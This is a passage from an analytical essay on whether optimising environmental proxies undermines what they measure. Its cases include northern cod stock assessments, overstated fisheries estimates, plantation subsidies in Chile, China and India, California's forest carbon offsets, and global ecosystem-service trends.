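*Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), by the environmental charity Oceana Canada, argues that the new status comes largely from changes to the benchmarks and not from a meaningful increase in cod. If the department's estimates are right, the charity goes too far in dismissing the increase in cod. But the department partly agrees about the benchmarks, acknowledging that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass supports.

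This can happen because the benchmarks come from the same model as the stock estimate. In the logistic example, suppose the sea becomes less productive and K falls from 1,000 to 800. The stock that would produce MSY then falls from 500 to 400. A stock of 350 goes from 70% of the benchmark to 88% and enters the healthy zone, even though it has not grown.

The department's tables imply that its lower limit for northern cod fell from about 276 kilotonnes in the 2024 assessment to about 238 in 2026. The healthy zone starts at twice the lower limit, so under the 2024 limit it would start at about 552 kilotonnes, and the current estimate of 542 would be just below it.

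The stock estimates themselves have also changed a great deal:

| Year | Spawning stock, 2024 assessment (kt) | Spawning stock, 2026 assessment (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 338 |

The 2024 version showed the stock shrinking by about a quarter in two years, while the 2026 version showed it growing over the same period. One reason is that the department left out data from tagged fish after 2020, because fishers were returning fewer tags than expected and nobody knows why. The errors are not all in the same direction. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) had concluded that the model was underestimating the spawning stock.

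Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the total catch under the new quota at more than 65,000 tonnes, including catches by foreign fleets and people fishing for their own food. Government scientists had modelled a similar catch of 64,301 tonnes a year. At that level, they estimated a 44% chance that the stock would be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if nobody fished, and a 5% chance that it would fall back into the Critical Zone.

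Those risks are moderate. The government describes the catch as 12% of the stock, far below the heavy fishing of the past. Apart from the stock estimate, capelin are near their highest level since the collapse and the cod are in better condition, which are both good signs. But individual cod are smaller for their age than in 2015, so each tonne of catch contains more fish. And if the latest stock estimate is as inflated as the 2022 estimate was, the true harvest rate is nearer 20%.

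### Are managed stocks recovering elsewhere?

Cod is the most famous failure in fisheries management, so it isn't representative. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) compiled trends for the stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their proposed target levels. Compared with them, stocks in regions with less developed management were harvested at three times the rate and were half as abundant.

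The comparison suggests that controlling the catch works, although countries that can afford intensive management differ from the rest in other ways too. Some managers now treat MSY as a limit to stay below, and *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013) notes a recent tendency in some regions to fish below it. In the logistic example, cutting the harvest rate from 20% to 15% reduces the long-run catch by only 6% and leaves 25% more fish in the water.

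Whether fish stocks appear to have reached their targets overall depends on how researchers average them. If five equally large stocks are at 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 times their targets, the mean is 1.06, which looks like recovery, but the median is 0.8 and three of the five are below target. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) combined five ways of averaging with two definitions of the target, and six of the ten results showed recovery. Up to 48% of stocks were still below target in 2016, and up to 46% had been declining over the latest ten years of data.

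Britten and colleagues agree that fishing pressure appears to be falling on most assessed stocks. Their results cast much more doubt on whether the recovery is complete than on whether management can help.

### How far assessments overstate the stock

Both of those studies rely on official stock assessments. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, tested the accuracy of such assessments. Nobody knows the true number of fish, so the researchers compared each older assessment's estimate for its final year with the newest assessment's estimate for the same year. They made 756 such comparisons across 230 stocks. Their main measure was the stock's size relative to its historical maximum.

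The older assessments were too high by 11.5% on average. They were more than 50% too high in 17% of cases and more than double in 8.5%. The errors were worst for overfished stocks, which often appeared to be growing in the last two years of an assessment. Later assessments showed that many of these recoveries had never happened. If current assessments have the same bias, 24 of the 230 stocks have fallen below a tenth of their maximum, rather than 13.

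A 20% harvest rate works well in a bad year, but it offers little protection against this sort of error, because the fleet takes 20% of fish that aren't there. The following table uses the same example stock as before and assumes that the error in estimating its size never goes away:

| Stock overestimated by | Stock, 20% rule | Catch, 20% rule | Stock, 15% rule | Catch, 15% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
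| 0% | 500 | 100 | 625 | 94 |
| 11.5% | 443 | 99 | 582 | 97 |
| 50% | 250 | 75 | 438 | 98 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 250 | 75 |

The average error that Edgar and colleagues found would barely affect the catch. The damage comes from large errors, which are most common in stocks already in poor condition. Aiming below the maximum yield gives managers considerable protection against the effects of such errors.

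The study appeared in *Science*, where Froese and Pauly's *Taking stock of global fisheries* (2024) endorsed its main finding that assessments were roughly right for sustainably fished stocks and much too high for overfished ones. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) also took the results seriously, though two of the researchers held Pew fellowships.

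The difference Edgar and colleagues found between overfished and sustainable stocks should be treated with some caution, because they sorted the stocks using the newest assessments, which contain errors of their own. A stock whose newest estimate is too low by chance is more likely to count as overfished, and its older estimates will then look too high. Chance errors in the other direction would make the older estimates for sustainable stocks look too low. The study found both patterns. Sorting the stocks by their status five years earlier changed little, but that status is still a model estimate. The problem doesn't affect the 11.5% average, which covers all the stocks, so the evidence for some overall bias is stronger than the evidence for how much the bias differs between the two groups.

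### Proxy, measurement or politics?

Scientists' overestimates of the northern cod stock probably did the most to turn its decline in the 1980s into a collapse. Canada's official harvest rule was already more cautious than maximum sustainable yield, and with accurate estimates it would have lowered the catch as the stock shrank. A better target would not have helped much while the estimates were too high.

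Politics made the error more damaging. Boats and fish plants depended on the catch, and after scientists revised their view in 1989, the government took three years to move from smaller quotas to a moratorium. Britten and colleagues note that managers have strong short-term reasons to choose the most optimistic reading of uncertain data, so poor measurement and political pressure tend to reinforce each other. Cold water and the loss of capelin would have hurt the cod under any policy, but a larger stock would have had more chance of surviving them.

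The cod collapse fits the three-part test only loosely. The forester's tables left out the soil, whereas cod managers depleted the stock they were trying to measure. They did overlook processes that the catch depended on, such as the supply of capelin, but there is little evidence that managing for cod destroyed the capelin.

The proxy matters more in the current dispute. Fisheries and Oceans Canada has not yet defined a target stock size or a maximum harvest rate for northern cod. The minister justified this year's increase by the stock's move into the healthy zone, but that status can improve because the model's benchmark falls, even if the number of cod does not rise.

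## Do targets for tree cover and carbon fail in the same way?

Targets for tree cover and carbon can mislead, but usually not in the way the timber tables did. Governments plant trees to hold soil on hillsides or take carbon dioxide out of the air, as well as for timber. They usually judge this environmental work by hectares covered, trees planted or tonnes of carbon stored. Planted area rarely depends on the rivers and wildlife that planting harms, so it can keep growing while they decline. Fire, drought and the death of seedlings do reduce tree cover and stored carbon, but often for reasons that have little to do with how managers pursued the target.

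### Chile's planting subsidies

From 1974 to 2012, under Decree Law 701, Chile paid landowners 75% of the cost of planting trees. The country had promoted planting since the 1930s, partly to stop erosion on poor farmland and partly to build up its timber industry. Argentina, Colombia and several of their neighbours later copied the scheme.

Plantations roughly doubled in area between 1986 and 2011. But planting was profitable anyway, so many owners would have done it without the money. A statistical model gives an estimate of how many. It uses satellite maps of land use at points one kilometre apart, and links each change of use to how profitable the alternatives were. These are the average changes from 1986 to 2011 over 1,000 simulations of each policy:

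| | Subsidy as paid | No subsidy | Subsidy that excludes native forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations (thousand ha) | +1,266 | +1,225 | +1,254 |
| Native forest (thousand ha) | −260 | −248 | −249 |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground (thousand tonnes) | +9,399 | +9,445 | +10,018 |

The subsidy accounts for about 42,000 hectares of plantation, or 3% of the expansion. Chile spent $408 million on it over those years, or roughly $9,800 for each extra hectare, although the average payment was $447 per hectare.

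It also accounts for the loss of about 12,000 hectares of native forest. The law restricted payments for land that was already forest, but officials rarely enforced the restriction, and some owners avoided it by first clearing the forest for farming.

The extra plantations stored no extra carbon overall. The estimated loss of 46,000 tonnes is smaller than its margin of error, so the true effect could be slightly positive. The rainforests of southern Chile hold about 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while a nearby plantation averages 37 over its rotation. Replacing one hectare of that rainforest with plantation therefore loses 109 tonnes, about as much as planting three hectares of bare ground gains. In central Chile, however, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than the native dry woodland.

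Native forest also has 14–41% more plant species than a comparable plantation. In the model, Chile would have avoided most of the damage to biodiversity and gained 573,000 tonnes of carbon if officials had excluded native forest from the subsidy. The model does not include records of which owners received money, so the results depend on the assumption that owners respond to a subsidy as they would to any other rise in profit. The exact number of hectares is therefore uncertain, but the benefit of excluding native forest is credible.

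Chile met its area target and lost native forest, but the plantations didn't need that forest to grow, so the case fails the dependence condition of the three-part test. It is closer to the protected-area targets, where governments met a percentage without protecting much wildlife. Despite the loss of native forest, Chile was planning in 2019 to revive the subsidy to meet its pledges under the Paris climate agreement.

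### Wildlife in China's planted forests

China's Grain-for-Green Program began in 1999, mainly to stop soil washing off steep farmland. It pays rural households to turn sloping fields back into forest or grassland. By 2013 it had created 27.8 million hectares of forest, an area larger than the United Kingdom, at a cost of about $47 billion.

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Opportunities for biodiversity gains under the world's largest reforestation programme*, searched the literature to find out what people had planted. Of 202 locations, 166 had monocultures and only three had native forest. They then counted birds and trapped bees in part of Sichuan province, in farmland, native forest and four kinds of planted forest.

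Mixed plantings of two to five tree species had 25–41% more bird species than farmland in winter, and about as many in the breeding season. Monocultures generally had as many bird species as farmland or fewer. Eucalyptus plantations had about as many bee species as farmland, but the other planted forests had 87–92% fewer. Planted forests of every kind generally had far fewer bird and bee species than native forest, despite that forest's long history of logging.

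The comparison with farmland is slightly uncertain. The programme had left so few steep fields that the researchers had to use flatter ones, which may support more or fewer species. The gap for bees is too large for the difference in slope to explain easily.

Cedar and bamboo can grow without bees, so losing bees doesn't threaten the planted area. But the programme also pays for fruit trees, and losing bees could reduce orchard harvests. This is a guess, because Hua and colleagues didn't measure pollination or fruit yields.

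Households would apparently have lost no income by planting mixtures. Interviews with 166 households found that mixed forests earned about as much as monocultures. But the typical household had only 0.4 hectares, and most of the mixed forests were neighbouring plots of different species. A government that wanted more mixed forests would have to get neighbours to plant different species.

Six years later, Hua (2022) and an international team made a much broader comparison, using 264 studies from 53 countries. They matched plantations with native forests in the same area. Some of the native forests had never been cleared, as far as anyone had recorded, while others had regrown or been replanted at about the same time as the plantation:

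| Plantations compared with | Long-standing native forest | Restored native forest of similar age |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance of each species | −29% | −32% |
| Plant matter above ground | −33% | +4% (could be zero) |
| Control of soil erosion | −61% | −80% (could be zero) |
| Water reaching streams | −13% | too few data |
| Wood volume | not compared | +223% |

Plantations performed worst at controlling erosion, which was the main purpose of Grain-for-Green. They probably still hold soil better than ploughed hillsides, although the table doesn't compare them with farmland. But by paying for hectares of forest, the programme got much less erosion control than native forest on the same land could eventually provide.

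The studies covered only plantings and restorations that had grown into forest. Anyone choosing between the two for a bare hillside also has to consider how often each fails.

### What plantations do well

The last row of the table is a strong argument for plantations, which held more than three times as much wood as restored native forest of the same age. The figure comes from only 20 matched pairs, but plantations also did better in separate records of yearly growth. Growing wood on planted land may also spare natural forest from logging.

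The case for carbon is less clear. Plantations and restored forests of similar age held similar amounts of plant matter, which is the better guide to carbon because native trees often have denser wood. Still, suppose that a plantation on degraded land stores carbon twice as fast as native regrowth. In this invented example, the plantation adds 6 tonnes per hectare a year and its owner fells it every 20 years, while the native forest adds 3 tonnes a year up to a limit of 150:

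| Year | Plantation (tonnes of carbon per ha) | Native regrowth (tonnes of carbon per ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 20, just before felling | 120 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 40, just before felling | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 60 | 150 |

Over the long run, the plantation averages 60 tonnes of carbon and the native forest 150, but an official who measures both sites in year 20 will conclude that the plantation is twice as good. The table assumes that all the carbon in felled wood is released to the air, so it understates the carbon stored by plantations that supply timber for buildings. A pulpwood plantation would still store less than the native forest, even with a generous allowance for carbon in its products, because most paper doesn't last long.

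A planner who needs carbon stored by 2045 and one who cares about 2100 could therefore reasonably disagree about which of the two sites is better. A target that specifies tonnes of carbon but no date favours whichever forest holds more when someone measures.

### Water downstream

Trees usually use more water than the grass or crops they replace. Their leaves catch rain that evaporates before it reaches the ground, and their roots draw more water from the soil. Evergreens do this all year.

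*Trading Water for Carbon with Biological Carbon Sequestration* (Jackson, Jobbágy and colleagues, 2005) draws on 504 yearly measurements from catchments (the areas that drain into particular streams) where people had planted trees on grassland, shrubland or farmland. Streamflow fell by 38% on average. In plantations 10 to 20 years old it fell by 52%, or 227 millimetres a year (2,270 cubic metres for each hectare planted). About one stream in eight dried up for at least a year.

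Planting trees is most likely to dry up streams in places with little rain. Suppose the trees use an extra 100 millimetres of water a year. If 1,500 millimetres of rain falls and half of it runs off, the stream loses 13% of its flow. If 600 millimetres falls and a tenth runs off, the trees could use all 60 millimetres of runoff and still need more.

Native forest also uses a lot of water. Combining the 38% loss with the 13% gap between plantations and native forest suggests that a stream carrying 100 units of water through grassland would carry about 62 through a plantation and 72 through native forest. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different places, but it suggests that most of the water loss would occur even with native trees.

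Whether trees' water use matters depends on who needs the water. In south-western Australia, farmers cleared eucalypt woodland, and the water table rose and brought salt to the surface. Salinity now affects 4.4 million hectares. Planting trees there is useful because they take up water and lower the water table again.

In most other places, towns and farms downstream are the ones that lose water. This loss is serious, but it doesn't undermine the target, because the plantation can keep growing. A manager who reports only hectares or tonnes of carbon therefore has nothing bad to report.

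Targets for tree cover and carbon could fail in the same way through the effects of plantations on soil. Jackson and colleagues found that soil was more acidic under plantations in 98 of 114 comparisons and usually held less calcium, magnesium and potassium. On the Argentine Pampas, groundwater beneath a eucalyptus plantation was about 15 times as conductive as groundwater nearby, a sign of far more salt. Either change might slow the growth of later crops of trees. However, the researchers had few measurements from second rotations, and the pines at Usutu show that some plantations can keep producing for several rotations.

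Robert Jackson himself said in Mongabay's *Tree plantations for carbon sequestration may cause environmental problems* (2005) that he thought planting trees would work as a climate measure, "at least for a few decades".

### Does China's regreening bring more rain?

Some of the water that trees release falls again as rain, perhaps in another region, so planting on a large enough scale might return part of the water it uses. Jackson and colleagues tested this with a climate model of the United States in which farmers converted 72 million hectares to trees. Rainfall increased only in northern Florida and southern Georgia. In the most densely planted areas, summer rainfall decreased by up to 30 millimetres a month.

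China has regreened so much land that researchers can look for the effect there. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Land Cover Changes Redistribute China's Water Resources Through Atmospheric Moisture Recycling*, used a model that tracks moisture through the air to estimate how vegetation changes affected water supply between 2001 and 2020. The changes, which included new forests, restored grassland and shifts in farmland, increased rainfall but increased evaporation more.

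The effects differed by region. Live Science's *China has planted so many trees it's changed the entire country's water* reports that less water was available in the eastern monsoon region and the arid north-west, which together make up 74% of China's land, and more was available on the Tibetan Plateau. An and colleagues found the largest decrease in the north-west, the region least able to spare water, mainly because its moisture blew to the plateau.

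*China at an Ecohydrological Crossroads, Part III*, a post on a blog about forests and climate, questions this result by pointing to a chart in the same study. The chart, based on a reconstruction of past weather, shows that China's total water supply rose over those two decades and evaporation fell.

Both results could be right. The chart reflects all causes, including weather changes unrelated to planting, while An and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of vegetation. So China may have had more water than before but less than it would have had without the new plants. The fall in evaporation is harder to reconcile with regreening, and it makes the estimate depend more heavily on the model.

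The effect might also change as the forests age, if older forests return more of their moisture as rain. For now, the stream measurements are much firmer evidence than either side's account of how the trees affect China's rainfall.

### Decades of planting in northern India

The trees planted in Chile and China did grow, but decades of planting in Kangra, a district in the Himalayan foothills of northern India, have achieved much less.

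In *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*, Coleman, Schultz and colleagues (2021) mapped 430 plantations there with villagers' help. They used satellite images from six years between 1991 and 2018 to estimate how much of each site had dense canopy, meaning that tree crowns shaded more than 40% of the ground. Because the forest department had planted the sites in different years, the researchers could compare each site's canopy before and after planting, and also compare it with other sites in the same area.

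Planting made no detectable difference to dense canopy, even after 20 years. The mix of trees also shifted slightly away from the broadleaved species that villagers prefer for firewood and fodder. Twenty-year-old plantations had about 10% less broadleaf cover than new ones.

Villagers got a little use out of the plantations. In a survey of 2,400 households, 42% used at least one for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9% of those users said they depended on it to a medium or high degree. Timber wasn't a benefit, because the state has banned felling living trees since 1986.

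Coleman and colleagues suggest two explanations. Farms and pastures already occupy most of the open land, so foresters plant where trees already grow and there is little room for more. The forest department also rewards its staff for meeting planting targets rather than for looking after the trees. Some foresters may choose species that villagers don't want, because those are more likely to survive neglect.

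The 40% cut-off misses gains below that level, so a site that went from 10% canopy to 35% would count as unchanged. The older images are also less reliable. But dense canopy should have appeared somewhere if the planting had worked well overall, and the researchers had expected Kangra to be a favourable case because it has better local government than much of India.

The average also includes sites that did well. In *Using machine learning to uncover synergies between forest restoration and livelihood support* (2024), Rana, Fischer and colleagues use four decades of plantation records from northern India to identify which conditions favour both forest cover and livelihoods. Larger plantations in Kangra already showed denser cover than smaller ones.

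Kangra's foresters may have met their target every year if it was the number of saplings planted, but they failed if it was forest cover. Either way, this is not a case of an output destroying its own source, because forest cover never rose in the first place.

### India's Green Credits, before and after revision

India's national government has since changed a planting target to deal with this problem. In October 2023 it set up the Green Credit Programme to reward companies and others for voluntary environmental work. *Shortcomings of Green Credits Scheme* (2024), the government's reply to a parliamentary question, describes the programme's main activity as planting on degraded land that state forest departments control. Companies can use the credits towards their social responsibility or environmental reporting obligations.

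The first method for calculating credits, from February 2024, required participants to plant 1,100 trees per hectare. They received credits immediately, based on the number of trees planted, according to The Week's *Govt links green credits for tree plantation to survival canopy cover* (2025). A company could therefore meet the target on the day of planting, and its credits did not depend on what happened to the trees afterwards.

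After criticism that the programme encouraged harmful practices, the environment ministry replaced the method on 29 August 2025. Mongabay India's *Green credit rules tweaked to favour canopy cover, remove trade provision* (2025) sets out the new terms. A site earns credits only after five years and only if its canopy density is at least 40%. It then earns one credit for each surviving tree. The ministry also stopped participants from trading credits.

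Three invented plots, each of one hectare, show what the change does:

| Plot | First method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 saplings; 200 survive, with 15% canopy | Credits for 1,100 trees | None |
| 1,100 saplings of a narrow-crowned species; 900 survive, with 45% canopy | Credits for 1,100 trees | 900 credits |
| 400 saplings of a broad-crowned species; 350 survive, with 45% canopy | None, because there are too few trees | 350 credits |

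The revision deals with the worst problem, since the company whose saplings died now gets nothing. Under these terms, many of the plantings in Kangra would probably have earned no credits. Satellites can also measure canopy cover, so checks don't have to rely on the planter's own report.

But the second plot still earns more than twice as much as the third for the same shade. A company that wants credits has an incentive to plant as many thin, fast-growing trees as will survive. The five-year wait also favours fast growers, because slower native species may take longer to reach 40%. None of the terms reward a mixture of species or discourage planting where streams are already low.

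The threshold also gives planters good reason to choose land that is already close to 40%, because a site at 39% earns nothing while one at 40% earns the full amount. On land where scattered trees and grass are natural, reaching 40% could mean shading out the grass. In Eos' *The Limits to Tree Planting in the Indian Himalayas*, policy researcher Meenakshi Kapoor argues that governments should stop assuming all land without forest is suitable for planting.

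Woo notes in *India Revises Green Credit Methodology of Tree Plantation Activity* that work done or approved under the first method remains valid, so some of the old credits will survive the reform. No plot can earn credits under the new terms until at least 2030, so there are no results yet by which to judge the revised measure.

### Carbon credits and fire

Forest carbon credits depend on whether the trees will still be there in fifty years, and a canopy check after five years is weak evidence of that. California limits companies' greenhouse gas emissions but lets them meet part of their obligations with *offsets*, credits for carbon that someone else has kept out of the air. Cullenward and Burtraw (2022) report in *Carbon Offsets* that companies used nearly 139 million of these credits between 2013 and 2020. About 80% of the programme's offset credits come from forests, which can be anywhere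 in the continental United States or in parts of coastal Alaska.

The carbon dioxide from burning coal or oil stays in the air so long that the effect is practically permanent, while a forest can burn at any time. California therefore requires each forest project to put some of its credits into a shared insurance fund, the *buffer pool*. If a fire destroys the carbon behind a credit, the state cancels a credit from the pool instead. The pool is supposed to cover such losses for 100 years.

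The insurance works only if the state sets the contributions high enough. Suppose projects contribute 4% of their credits to cover fire. If fires release 0.04% of the stored carbon a year, the contributions last a century. If the true rate is 0.4%, they run out in ten years, and fires release about a third of the carbon within a hundred years (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33).

*California’s forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022) compares the pool of credits set aside to cover carbon losses with the losses so far. In less than a decade, wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of the whole pool and at least 95% of the credits meant to cover fire for a century. A single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits set aside for disease and insects.

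*California forest carbon buffer pool update* (Badgley and Cullenward, 2022) calls the pool "effectively insolvent". This is a forecast, since about four-fifths of the credits were still there and new projects add more. The state could keep covering fires for some time with credits meant for other risks, but that would leave fewer credits for those risks, which remain. Cullenward also helped write the committee report on California's offsets, so the two sources aren't independent of each other.

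Grist reports that at least six large carbon offset sites in California, Oregon and Washington burned within five years, including one on the Colville reservation.

Here the loss does affect the target, because the credits represent carbon stored in those trees. Germany's official estimates were similarly based on a growing forest while drought and beetles were killing the trees. Both calculations treated the carbon stock as safe, although it can vanish in one summer.

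That makes the credits unreliable, but it doesn't show that managing forests for carbon caused the fires. It might have contributed, because owners who earn money for each tonne have a reason to keep their forests dense, and in dry country a dense forest has more to burn. To find out, researchers would have to compare credited forests with similar uncredited ones nearby over the same fire seasons.

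## How general is the pattern, and when does it fail to appear?

The cases of Germany's spruce, Canada's cod and California's burnt carbon projects are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often proxy optimisation ends badly. Surveys that cover many ecosystems, whether or not anything went wrong in them, are better evidence of how often it does.

### What the global assessments found

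The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment traced 24 ecosystem services over about half a century. Food production rose roughly two and a half times and timber production by more than half, while wood harvests for pulp and paper tripled. Yet people were degrading 15 of the 24 services or using them unsustainably:

| Supply | Products | Regulating services | Cultural services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Crops, livestock, farmed fish | Global climate | None |
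| Mixed | Timber, cotton | Water flow, disease control | Recreation and tourism |
| Falling | Fuel wood, fresh water, wild fish, wild foods, genetic resources, natural medicines and other biochemicals | Air quality, local climate, erosion control, water quality, pest control, pollination, protection from natural hazards | Spiritual value, beauty |

Six of the 15 declining services are products, which the usual summary, that products rose while natural processes declined, leaves out. Farmers deliberately raise and sell all the products that rose, whereas most of the products that fell come from the wild.

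IPBES's first global assessment reported a similar pattern (Díaz, Settele and colleagues, 2019, *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report*). Since 1970, the raw timber harvest had grown by 45% and the value of crop production had roughly tripled, while 14 of the 18 categories of benefit that people get from nature had declined.

Brauman, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Global trends in nature's contributions to people*, reviewed more than 2,000 articles as part of the same project, so their results don't independently confirm it. They also distinguish what nature could provide from what people actually receive. For example, a wetland may filter out more pollution when a river carries more of it, so people receive more of the service even as the water gets dirtier. Nature's potential to contribute fell in most categories, but the effect on people's lives clearly worsened in only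 half of them, partly because people adapted or found substitutes.

The latest major update, IPBES's *The Interlinkages among Biodiversity, Water, Food and Health* (2025), reports that every biodiversity indicator it assessed had fallen by 2 to 6% per decade for the past 30 to 50 years. Over 50 years, that compounds to a loss of 10 to 27%. According to the report, growth in food production has also generally improved health and helped more children survive.

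These assessments show crop output rising and pollinators declining over the same decades. This meets the first two conditions of the three-part test only loosely, because the gains and losses may have happened on different land. The assessments provide much less evidence of dependence. Díaz and colleagues provide the closest evidence, reporting that land degradation has reduced productivity on 23% of the world's land and that pollinator loss puts $235–577 billion of crops a year at risk, roughly 9–22% of the value of world crop production in 2016. The first figure measures a loss that has already happened, but it covers every kind of degradation. The second estimates what farmers could lose, and total crop output was still growing.

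### How often do services trade off?

The Millennium Assessment's trends had a clear direction for 19 of its 24 services, which allows a crude count across 171 possible pairs. One service rose while the other fell in 60 pairs, both rose in six, and both fell in 105. Most pairs therefore moved together, but nearly always downwards, so counting every such pair as a "synergy" would mislead readers.

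Global trends also can't show whether one service declined because another rose. Comparisons of matched sites are better evidence. In Hua's comparison, plantations held more wood than native forest but controlled erosion less well. But some practices raise several services at once. Farming methods that improve the soil, for example, can increase yields, store carbon and keep water cleaner, according to Díaz and colleagues.

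When growing a crop damages an ecosystem service, this undermines production only if the crop needs that service. Maney, Sassen and Giller (2024), in *Are agricultural commodity production systems at risk from local biodiversity loss?*, examined this for cocoa, coffee, cotton, oil palm, rubber, soya, sugar cane and tea. They collected 163 findings on whether growing these crops harms particular groups of species, and 151 on whether the crops benefit from those species.

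For each crop, service and group of species, they estimated the chance that a finding would support harm and the chance that a finding would support dependence, then multiplied the two to get a combined score. Suppose 7 of 10 findings support harm and 8 of 10 support dependence. Because their method starts by treating every probability as equally likely, it estimates the chances as 0.67 and 0.75 rather than 0.7 and 0.8, and the combined score is 0.5.

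Many combinations scored highly. Coffee, cocoa and soya, for example, are probably at risk from losing ants, bees or birds that they also harm. But there were clear exceptions:

- A weevil that lives in the oil palm itself pollinates the crop, and the destruction of surrounding habitat isn't known to affect it.
- Spiders may control pests in tea, but tea plantations seem to do them little harm.
- Maney and colleagues found no studies linking the diversity of pests' natural enemies to yields of rubber or sugar cane.

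The score measures agreement among findings, so 0.5 doesn't mean half the harvest is at risk. The review also covered only species that researchers already knew or assumed to be useful. Usually a few species, often the most common ones, provide most of the benefit, so a farm could lose many rare species before its yields suffered.

### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 intensively managed forests and fisheries collapse, and that researchers write about half of the collapses but only 1% of the other 950 cases. The literature then contains 25 collapses and about 10 cases without one. About 70% of the published cases ended in collapse, although the true rate is 5%.

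Collecting only failures also makes it hard to identify their cause. If all 50 collapsed systems relied on a single species, but so did 900 of the 950 that did not collapse, the collapse rate for monocultures would be 5.3%, hardly above the overall rate of 5%. Someone who looked only at the collapsed systems could mistake them for strong evidence against monocultures.

Cox proposes treating each step in the theory of command and control as a separate prediction that researchers could check case by case. This would help most if they chose the cases before knowing the outcomes. The satellite study of Brazilian eucalypts came closer to this than most work on plantations, and it found no regional collapse in yields.

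The evidence also understates the problem in some ways, because small losses often go unrecorded and places with good records tend to be better managed. Famous cases probably exaggerate how often managed systems collapse, but not how often they decline slightly.

### The environmentalist's paradox

Human well-being rose over the past half-century even as ecosystem services declined, which suggests that losing these services does not quickly make people worse off. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010) assessed four explanations for this in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*.

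One possible explanation is that people measured well-being badly. The Millennium Assessment relied on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues looked for other global measures that had got worse and found only a few, such as the number of people displaced by war. Economic damage from natural disasters had tripled since 1975, but deaths had fallen. Poor and rural countries were often improving at least as fast as rich and urban ones.

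They rejected this explanation, and I think they were right. Income rises when a country sells off its forests, so part of the index can reward the depletion in question. But child survival and literacy also improved, and selling timber doesn't directly raise those. My reservation is that comparing whole countries could still hide poor villagers who were losing out while their country prospered.

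Another explanation is that food matters more than other ecosystem services. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues cite an estimate that the Green Revolution raised calorie intake in many developing countries by up to 14.4% and reduced child malnourishment by up to 7.9%. They concluded that, worldwide, the gains from food currently outweigh the harm from losing other services.

The evidence on those other services is much more limited. Countries with more forest or cleaner water didn't have systematically higher development scores, but differences in health care, schools and government could easily hide an effect. Local studies do find large losses. In Thailand, converting a small area of mangrove to shrimp farms raised the total value of the coast, but converting more lowered it, because the mangroves also supplied wood, sheltered young fish and protected the shore from floods. Land damage has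 also reduced food production itself, as in the American Dust Bowl.

Technology might instead have freed people from depending on ecosystems. Farmers now grow more food on each hectare, and about 40% of the protein people eat depends on nitrogen fertiliser made with fossil fuels. But total demand has grown faster than efficiency. In the figures Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues use, carbon use per dollar of output fell by 1.3% a year while the world economy grew by 3.2% a year. At those rates, total carbon use doubles in about 37 years.

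Many services also have no good substitute. A review of mangroves, coral reefs and seagrass identified 19 services and found that people had replaced only five of them with single-purpose technology, such as fish farms and water treatment plants. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues therefore accepted that people use nature more efficiently but rejected the claim that people no longer depend on it.

Accounts can make this dependence look smaller than it is. *Distinguishing anthropogenic and natural contributions to coproduction of national crop yields globally* cites a study of six arable crops in which nature's contribution, estimated from the income left after other costs, came to 12% of revenue. But a farmer who lost all natural soil fertility, rainfall and pollination would lose far more than 12% of the crop.

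The remaining explanation is that the harm hasn't happened yet. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* treats the whole biosphere rather like the fish stock in the earlier model, so people could grow richer for decades while depleting it.

Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues found strong theoretical support for such a delay but only weak evidence of one worldwide. The idea is also hard to disprove, because anyone who expects a decline can respond to another good year by predicting a longer delay. Fourteen years after their paper, IPBES still found that more food had generally meant better health. That is evidence against a short delay, but little evidence either way about a long one.

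Food and partial substitution probably explain most of the paradox so far. This is good evidence that rising production needn't make people worse off in the short term, and it is consistent with the many plantations that kept growing. But the same methods may not keep working once people have used up more of the soil, fresh water and wild fish.

### Does high-yield production spare wild land?

Intensive farms and plantations may damage the land they use but need less of it. The area required is simply:

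land = demand ÷ yield

If yield doubles and demand rises by half, people need 25% less land. Based on the wood volumes in Hua's comparison, 31 hectares of plantation could supply as much wood as 100 hectares of restored native forest, so the other 69 hectares could stay wild.

Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues report that gains from fertiliser have so far exceeded the losses from poorer soil and have slowed the spread of farmland. But the spread has not stopped. Farming covers more than a third of the world's land, and according to Díaz and colleagues, 32 million hectares of primary or recovering forest disappeared from the most species-rich tropics between 2010 and 2015. People might have cleared more without higher yields.

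The main objection to the idea that high yields spare land is that they also make production more profitable or its products cheaper. If demand rises by 150% when yield doubles, producers need 25% more land. In Chile, profitable plantations expanded while native forest shrank. High yields can spare land, but owners still need a reason not to clear it, such as an enforced law or a lack of buyers.

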